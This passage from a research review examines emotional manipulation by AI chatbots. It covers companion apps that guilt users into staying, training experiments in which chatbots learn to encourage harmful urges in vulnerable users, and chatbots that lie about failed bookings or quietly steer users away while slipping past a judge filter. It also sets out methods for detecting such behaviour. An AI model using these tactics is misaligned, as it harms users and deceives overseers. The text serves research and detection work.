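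The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. The share across all 1,200 farewells, including those to Flourish, was 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, people in a different group each read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

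| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: the chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: the chatbot demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
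| Fear of missing out: the chatbot has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five messages kept people talking longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The message that appealed to fear of missing out worked best, and the paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" is based on it. The multiple is so large partly because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. The actual gain was about three and a half messages and 82 seconds.

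### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, people rated how angry, curious, guilty and interested in continuing for fun they had felt when they read the reply. De Freitas and colleagues then tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra engagement. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote short, sharp replies.

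Guilt didn't explain them either, even when the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user. This may be because people had known Jessie for just 15 minutes. Guilt could matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but the experiment can't test that.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. One person told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave, but a system that counts messages would score it as a success.

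In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, fear of missing out worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic, at least, does not depend on a close bond. It made people more curious but did not increase their enjoyment.

An important weakness of these experiments is that people said goodbye because the researchers told them to, in a paid study that required them to stay until then. Outside the study, people may be harder to delay if they have a train to catch, or easier if they are lonely.

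### The cost to the company

The last experiment tested whether manipulative farewells might drive users away or damage a company's reputation. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange with a companion from a fictional company. They then rated their intention to quit, how likely they would be to criticise the app to others, how liable the company was, and whether it deserved to be sued.

Restraint and emotional neglect increased all four ratings. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to quit and to criticise the app, while the premature-exit message increased only perceived liability. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, did not significantly increase any of the ratings. It closely resembles the disguised pressure that training a system for long-term use would favour.

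The comparison may understate how badly people react to the manipulative replies. For this experiment, the researchers replaced Jessie's warm goodbye with a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which some people may have disliked too. The ratings also came from people imagining one conversation, and nobody measured whether real users quit after months of manipulative messages.

In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. Yet in his experiment, people rated a message that used this tactic as significantly more manipulative than a neutral one. They can apparently recognise the tactic when a researcher asks about it, even if they don't resent it much. Recognising it may offer some protection. According to a later summary of the research by Harvard VPAL (*Emotional Manipulation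 by AI Companions*, 2026), curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent.

### Whether training produced the farewells

The audit established what companion apps send to people who say goodbye, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from side effects of fine-tuning. At least four explanations are possible, and each suggests a different test.

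| Explanation | Why it is plausible | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded longer use | Longer use earns the companies money, and Chai has used such a reward | Train versions that differ only in the weight on engagement, then send them the same goodbyes |
| Companies or users selected what held attention | Companies keep successful versions, and popular characters get more exposure | Compare released versions with rejected ones, and popular characters with obscure ones |
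| Someone wrote it into the instructions | A character's description may call for a possessive or needy partner | Run the same model without the description |
| The model copied human writing | Characters in novels beg and cling, and hosts politely protest when guests leave | Test the model before any training on engagement |

The differences between apps do not establish whether rewarding longer conversations leads to manipulative farewells. Chai is the only app in the audit with a published experiment on that reward, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it. This is only weak evidence against a simple link, because the experiment took place two years before the audit and Chai may have changed its system since. The audit found no manipulation by Flourish, which fits the idea that a company's aims matter, but Flourish could also differ from the other apps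 in its model, instructions and users.

Some of the replies look like role-play. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be following a script for a dramatic romance. The audit may also have encouraged protests about leaving too soon. The researchers told GPT-4o to ask questions that would draw out detailed, engaging replies, and it then left after four exchanges. A person might also respond to that with "You're leaving already?"

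*Spook the Machine* (Brinkmann, Yakura et al., 2026) shows how easily instructions alone can produce an emotional display, without any reward for engagement. In an online game over Halloween 2024, 832 people created images to frighten AI characters with phobias, such as a fear of losing data. GPT-4o wrote the characters' reactions. The researchers instructed it to make some characters cold and logical and others anxious, and the most frightened ones begged for mercy.

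After a failed attempt, players facing an emotional character took longer before trying again. They also learned faster from other players' successful images, but their own images were no more frightening or varied. Brinkmann and colleagues interpret the longer pauses as deeper engagement, but the pauses don't show that players were more persistent. Emotional displays might help a system rewarded for minutes of use, but they would not help one rewarded for the quality of people's work.

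Companies could tell the explanations apart most convincingly, because they have the earlier versions of their models and can retrain them with different rewards, as Meta did with hearts. Outsiders have fewer options, but Chai's researchers published their models and training data, so anyone could check whether the reward model scores a clinging goodbye above a plain one. If it does, the reward favours the tactic, but this would not show that the app's current goodbyes result from that reward.

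### Attachment, dependence and addiction

People who keep returning to a companion app may be addicted to it, attached to it or finding it useful. Researchers disagree about which description fits, and they can't determine this by counting return visits.

According to Harvard D3, De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirm people and carry little risk of rejection. Attachment can become dysfunctional, for example when a companion responds inconsistently and makes the user anxious, but he does not consider it harmful in itself.

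UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research which found that some people develop addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect their daily lives. The research suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, meaning a compulsion to do an activity rather than take a drug. They are mainly concerned that such use might reinforce false beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, contribute to psychotic symptoms.

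*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists, because there is too little evidence that heavy use harms people or stops them functioning. According to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, there is no official clinical diagnosis for addiction to social chatbots. Researchers have instead adapted criteria from other behavioural addictions, such as problematic gaming. These criteria make it easy to find people who appear addicted, because someone who relies on a chatbot all day for work may agree with many of the same statements as someone who can't stop using one.

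Large figures for dependence need careful interpretation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence. But *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against automatically treating a score on a dependence scale as a sign of addiction or harm.

When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users described grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but accepts that they may not amount to a clinical condition. People also grieve when a friend moves away, so grief alone cannot distinguish addiction from attachment.

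There is some evidence that emotional pressure contributes to dependence. The same scoping review on mental health harms describes an analysis of Replika users' forum posts, which found that the chatbot's intense expressions of need may encourage dependence. These expressions resemble the "emotional neglect" farewells in the audit. However, people who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than most users, and their posts can't establish whether its expressions of need caused the attachment.

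*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the narrower question of whether someone suffers lasting distress or disruption because they can't adapt to losing one particular companion, even when an equally capable one is available. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome. Such a test could distinguish a person who can't cope without a particular companion from one who returns every day for help with spreadsheets, which a reward for return visits does not do.

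## Experiments that train models on exploitable simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training can teach a chatbot to pressure people, which an audit of a finished companion app cannot establish. They trained a well-behaved chatbot on ratings from simulated users and compared its behaviour before and after. Language models played the users, so the researchers could choose how many were exploitable.

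### The training loop

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations, replying once or twice in each.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest.
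4. Training made replies like those with a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs-down less likely.

The researchers repeated the process with each updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They derived the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ratings because the simulators were bad at giving it only occasionally, as real users do. A company could run the same loop on real people by repeatedly releasing a chatbot, collecting users' feedback and retraining it.

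The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of user feedback because it needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. Standard methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which ordinary users rarely do. Williams and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method that trained the model to imitate only the best conversations, though the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

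Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot was never given the same one twice, so it could raise its ratings only by learning tactics that worked across many users.

### Four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user was exploitable. The table shows what each setting rewarded and what the chatbot learned.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
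|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gamble, steal or take drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, hotel or table, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
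| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, which is what one would expect if the reward caused it. The model must have learned to write such replies from human text, but it hardly ever wrote them until the ratings rewarded it for doing so.

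The therapy setting comes closest to emotional manipulation, because the chatbot learned to tell users that it was proud of them and that their worst impulses were reasonable. The booking setting mostly involves deception, but one tactic targeted the user's feelings. After a booking failed, the chatbot might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

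Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants it to support a harmful urge, and many people would rate an uncomfortable truth highly. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of exploitable users and others. The chatbot saw brief notes on each user's job, history and character, like those in an app's memory feature. The notes implied that the exploitable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

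When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This combination earns the most reward. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable group got smaller. The researchers also gave a trained chatbot two versions of a user with the same problem, changing only the character traits. It encouraged one to go ahead and advised the other against it.

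The notes on exploitable users were almost explicit about whom to exploit, so the researchers also tried less obvious cues. Half the users in these experiments were exploitable.

| What distinguished exploitable users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Their notes mentioned red things they owned or liked, while other users' notes mentioned blue ones | The chatbot learned to target them, faster than when the notes implied gullibility |
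| There were no notes, but the opening message made the type of user fairly clear | It again learned faster |
| There were no notes, and the opening message gave little away | It struggled when it could reply only once, but not in conversations of two turns |
| The openings were identical, so only the user's next message could help | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others |

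The result with colours suggests that a system can target vulnerable people without any concept of vulnerability, as long as something it can observe correlates with users' ratings. Deleting sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory would therefore offer limited protection. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning by making the safety-trained model more careful at first.

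When conversations with both kinds of user began identically, the chatbot often mistook one kind for the other, and a fifth of its conversations with users who did not want harmful encouragement were still harmful. The researchers expect this proportion to depend on how common exploitable users are.

### When the system cannot tell users apart

Most people do not say when they want flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when it cannot tell which users want to be flattered. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to comfort simulated users. The reward was an emotion score at the end of each dialogue. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half.

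They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues had used. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34% to 36%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users during training raised it by three or four points.

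When about a quarter of the training users sought validation, the model also sided more often with posters who had done nothing wrong, up from 61% to between 67% and 78%. It had lowered its standard for siding with anyone, but had not become worse at recognising who was at fault. Asking for honesty did not help much. Endorsement rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points among those who did not ask.

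When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it learned to target its flattery. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Hiding information about users therefore seems to replace one harm, flattery concentrated on the people who want it, with another, somewhat more flattery for everyone.

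Most of the effect remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the dialogue by a model that was not given the user's goal. However, the rating model was given the user's reactions, so its ratings probably reflected the same preference indirectly.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy, and both worked less well than they expected. The simpler remedy mixed the user ratings with examples from public safety datasets, in which people had marked helpful and harmless replies as better. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

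The other remedy was a filter. Before each update, a judging model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed those it considered harmful, whatever the user had thought of them. The researchers tried four versions:

- The judge answered a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and vetoed conversations were discarded.
- It answered the same question with the help of a written list of principles.
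- It scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- It answered the general question, but vetoed conversations became examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and combining versions did not add up their advantages. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is harder to catch, since a user will eventually discover that a ticket does not exist but may never suspect that a remark about the weather was meant to put them off booking. The judge still let much of the steering through, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

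The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. It removed most of the harmful conversations from the training data, but the chatbot kept producing them. The chatbot apparently learned from borderline conversations that the judge considered acceptable, and generalised from them to more harmful behaviour.

### What standard tests showed

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models, which encouraged theft and drug use, two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests checked whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question, or its opinion of a poem or argument, to suit the user. The toxicity test had the model complete sentences and checked the results for offensive language.

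Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse on the tests than the original model. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not change. Mixing in safety data improved the scores, but most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting remained, so a developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety data worked.

The tests missed the problem even though the learned behaviour carried over to new situations of the same kind and sometimes to different settings. A model trained only to give advice on risky activities, for instance, consistently lied about bookings. The tests probably failed because quiz questions contain nothing like the cues that set off the behaviour. Two years later, the standard tests of sycophancy and empathy that Zhang and colleagues tried also failed to detect that their model needed less reason to side with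 people.

### Reasons the model gave

Williams and colleagues took a chatbot trained in the therapy setting, where 10% of users were exploitable, and gave it a scratchpad to reason in before answering. Users could not see the scratchpad, and the chatbot had not used one during training. Its first explanations were vague, so the researchers told it to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation.

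In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. For example, it argued that a man tempted to take drugs needed them to keep his job. When the researchers wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, the chatbot still recommended the drug, and sometimes misread the notes to make the recommendation seem sensible. The researchers found only one example in which writing out its reasons led the chatbot to advise against the harmful behavior.

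The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained the same Llama model on other tasks and found that motivated reasoning increased as training went on.

Some of the reasoning was openly manipulative, with plans to use a user's trust or make the user more dependent on the chatbot. In rare cases, it did not mention the user's welfare at all. This is only weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer, and instructions to keep looking for a deeper motive may encourage it to make up a dramatic one. The evidence for the behaviour itself is stronger, since it does not depend on what the scratchpad contained.

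### Whether the settings made harm inevitable

One could object that the researchers rewarded harmful behaviour and then found it. In the advice setting, users who did something risky had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly for it. The booking tool failed every time, so the chatbot had no honest way to give users what they wanted. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They add that it can emerge even if only a small minority of users give this kind of feedback.

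This reply works best for the therapy setting, where the researchers tested a small minority of exploitable users. It is plausible that 2% of people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that supports a bad decision. For the advice setting, they only suggest that a chatbot might learn to pick out the people likely to enjoy the risk.

A less contrived experiment found smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote competing messages for an audience of 20 simulated people, and training favoured the message most of them preferred. The researchers did not design the audience to reward deception, and they told the models to stay truthful.

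Trained models produced misleading, inflammatory or harmful content more often than the original models in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the changes were small. Llama misrepresented products in 2.6% of its sales pitches after one kind of training, up from 2.3%. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Populist rhetoric in election messages, which is closer to emotional pressure, rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama.

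Each message went to the whole audience, so the models in that study could not learn to target particular people. The average change may therefore understate what a chatbot would learn about its most susceptible users.

### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

The simulated users might also respond in ways that real people don't. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares how real people and simulated users talk with chatbots. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots, and became increasingly so as the conversation went on, whereas real people were less sycophantic than the chatbots. This matters most for the advice setting, where the simulated user decided whether to take a risk after reading the chatbot's reply. If simulated users are too agreeable, the experiment exaggerates how easily a chatbot can talk people into things.

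A system may also learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that no human shares. According to *LOGIGEN* (2026), AI agents trained with a simulated user can learn to exploit its predictable phrasing, which raises their reward without making them better at the task. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem. The tactics in the therapy and booking settings do not seem to rely on such quirks, since a person might plausibly reward support for an urge or news of a successful booking. But how quickly the chatbot learned these tactics, and how extreme they became, could well depend on the simulator.

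El and Zou provide some evidence that what a model learns from simulated people can transfer to real ones. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained on simulated customers. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. The training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but the result does not establish that deception was the reason.

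Williams and colleagues used simulated users because training on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical, since the chatbot might have encouraged someone to relapse. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is weak evidence at most that the training was responsible, because such platforms may also attract more vulnerable users.

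Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with real users. Meta trained a model on real people's heart reactions, but it measured averages across all users, which would hardly reveal a tactic aimed at a small minority.

### Larger and newer models

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, and harmful behaviour increased significantly in all of them. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than three times as many as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even in 2024. Testing a larger model was useful because more capable models might be harder to corrupt. The researchers spent less time adjusting the training for the Gemma-2 models, so they expect these results to understate what is possible.

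The later studies did not use much larger models. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as did El and Zou. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a leading AI company's current models, although these companies could run one more easily than anyone else.

Zhang and colleagues also examined six publicly released models that other researchers had trained to be empathetic. Five of them sided more often than the models they were built from with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. These models differed from their originals in several ways, so this comparison does not show what caused the change.

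Newer models can exploit customers' vulnerability when a company tells them what to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option it would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so, and twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles as an argument. In one example, an airline's assistant cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The one model that mostly did not steer customers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

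These models were following instructions, so the study does not show that a reward would teach them the same tactic. But it does make it more likely that current models are capable of it. GPT-6.1-sol's restraint is encouraging, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct also behaved well before ratings-based training.

Another gap is longer conversations, since dependence has no time to build up over one or two replies. Williams and colleagues rewarded the chatbot over up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than the short version. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Zhang and colleagues trained on full dialogues with a reward at the end, but tested their model on single replies. Neither experiment followed a simulated user across weeks of separate conversations.

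### A disputed study with human evaluators

One training experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), did test its results on people, though it studied factual errors rather than emotional pressure. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories or to write computer programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgements of this task. For the programs, the reward came from two simple automatic checks, chosen to resemble those that people ran themselves.

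The researchers then had people judge each model's answers from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own checks. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
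|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple checks | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate, so approval rose mainly because evaluators made more mistakes. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so the mistakes were not due to laziness. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few checks that evaluators wrote.

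Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, it cut the stories off so early that, in an estimated 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore had little chance of answering accurately. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it had no way to reward accuracy. Learning to sound convincing was almost the only way left to raise the reward.

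Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story and using a newer Llama model that could process it. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. Most of this gain came from restoring the missing text. When they used the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

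The original researchers defended their design by arguing that real evaluators often lack the time or information to check an answer. This is true of many chatbot users, but a model that cannot read the story it is answering questions about is not a fair test of ordinary training. The dispute suggests that training is likely to favour persuasion over accuracy when neither the system nor its judge can tell what is right, because persuasion is then the only way left to gain reward. A system that can gain more reward by being right may have little reason to mislead. The booking setting partly shares this problem, because the tool always failed and the chatbot could not succeed honestly.

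Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or correct the other two versions. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original figures show how strongly this incentive affects models in ordinary training. Micah Carroll, who co-wrote this critique, also co-led the 2024 study of simulated users. That study had cited the result with human evaluators as evidence that its own findings would hold for real people, and the critique makes this evidence much weaker.

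## Detecting learned manipulation

To find out whether training on user feedback taught a system to manipulate people, a developer has to compare the system with a version from before that training, or with one trained on a different reward. Manipulative messages alone are not enough evidence, because they can also come from designers or from human-written text.

The simplest method requires only conversation transcripts. Others require the ability to send messages to the system, volunteers to talk to it, or access to its internal workings.

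### Reading transcripts

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are exploitable and that it manipulates them in 80% of their conversations. If all users have the same number of conversations, 1.6% of conversations are manipulative. A judge who never made a mistake would need to read 186 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one manipulative conversation. The chance of seeing none in n conversations is 0.984ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 186.

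Real judges do make mistakes. If a judge catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 10,000 conversations would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Not manipulative | 492 | 9,348 | 9,840 |

Only 144 of the 636 flags, or 23%, are correct. A person could check the flagged conversations, but the flags alone are weak evidence that training changed anything, because a chatbot that never manipulated anyone would still get about 500. The difference between the two flag rates reaches two standard errors only after roughly 2,300 conversations with each version.

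Automatic judges can be much worse than this one. Jiang and colleagues tested them on replies from customer-service chatbots that were pushing a company's preferred option. In half the replies, the chatbot exploited something the customer had said about their situation, and in the other half it did not. General-purpose language models identified the exploitative replies with only 52% to 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and up to 83% when they also had the customer's message.

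These trained detectors missed 14% to 30% of exploitative replies when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability, but only 3% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite. This may be because replies that comfort a worried customer use many of the same words as replies that exploit the worry.

Transcripts also contain little evidence of where the pressure came from. When the researchers told chatbots to hide their sales goal, two people who read 50 replies were right only 56% and 66% of the time about whether the company had set such a goal. Pressure learned from a reward might be just as hard to trace.

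### Anthropic's study of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user's distress or attachment to the chatbot.

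The most common severe problem, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about 0.3%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. An auditor with limited time could therefore learn more by reading conversations about relationships than by sampling at random. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was most often by sycophantically validating what the user already thought.

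The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test, and the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But small errors can distort the estimate for a behaviour this rare. If the larger model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in a thousand as severe, those mistakes alone would exceed the 0.076% rate, and agreement to within one level does not rule out such errors.

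In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the models, because the kind of people who submit ratings may also have changed. The study measured potential for harm, including cases where users asked Claude to make their decisions for them, so its figures are not rates of manipulation.

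### Benchmarks

Manipulation can take a long time to turn up in ordinary conversations, so some researchers write prompts designed to provoke it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) sent 660 such prompts to 14 models and used three language models to judge the replies. The prompts covered six kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, and "user retention", which means cultivating a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is.

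The judges found unwanted behaviour in 48% of the conversations. User retention appeared in 77% of the tests designed for it, but sycophancy appeared in only 13% of its tests. Overall rates for the models, all now old, ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These figures don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, because the prompts were meant to elicit it. The researchers also could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which might make the products behave better or worse.

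Later benchmarks cover more tactics. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples with paired safe and unsafe replies, which developers could also use to check whether a judge can tell the two apart. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn conversations and scored each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so manipulation does not simply increase with capability.

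In the *CogManip* conversations, flattery was among the most common tactics, and flat denial of facts never occurred. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to users giving up their own judgement. However, GPT-4o both simulated the users and judged the conversations automatically, so this result may not apply to people. Each scenario also gave the tested model a hidden objective, so the scores partly measure instruction-following.

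*INTIMA* (2025) sorts chatbot replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. A reply counts as reinforcing if, for example, it presents the chatbot as better than human company. De Freitas and colleagues ran a narrower audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye, which is when a system rewarded for time spent would gain most from pressuring them to stay.

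Benchmarks can miss targeted manipulation, as standard tests often did with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. Human testers sometimes notice problems that no benchmark covers, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update.

### Changing one sentence

A paired test sends the system two messages that are identical except that one contains a sign of vulnerability. This makes manipulation easier to detect than it is in random transcripts. In the example above, the chatbot manipulates exploitable users 80% of the time, so the imperfect judge would flag 73% of its replies to messages with the sign (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05) and 5% of its replies to those without, a gap of 68 percentage points. In random conversations, the gap between the manipulative chatbot and a harmless one was only 1.36 points, a fiftieth as large, because only one user in fifty was exploitable.

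Ten pairs might then be enough. The judge would flag only the reply to the vulnerable user in about seven of them. If the sign of vulnerability made no difference, the chance of all seven one-sided flags falling on that side would be 1 in 128.

This calculation is the idea behind McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both replies get the same verdict and checks whether the remaining pairs differ more often in one direction than the other. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) used the test to study how chatbots respond to requests to justify abusive behaviour. The researchers sent each system 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim's relationship to the abuser.

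A single paired test shows that a system treats two people differently, but not that training taught it to. For that, a developer can run the same pairs before and after training and calculate

targeting = (rate after − rate before, with the sign) − (rate after − rate before, without it)

Suppose training raises the rate of exploitative replies from 1% to 15% for vulnerable users and from 1% to 5% for others. The general increase is 4 percentage points, and vulnerable users see an additional increase of 10 points.

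Jiang and colleagues used this calculation to measure the effect of a company's hidden instructions rather than of training. In one pair of messages, the customer said either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across nine open models, the instructions raised exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

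The other signs of vulnerability did not have this effect. Customers who said they did not understand the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no significant difference. Effects also varied by model. The effect of lacking money was 21.6 points in the newest Gemini model tested but −6.7 points in GPT-5.4-mini.

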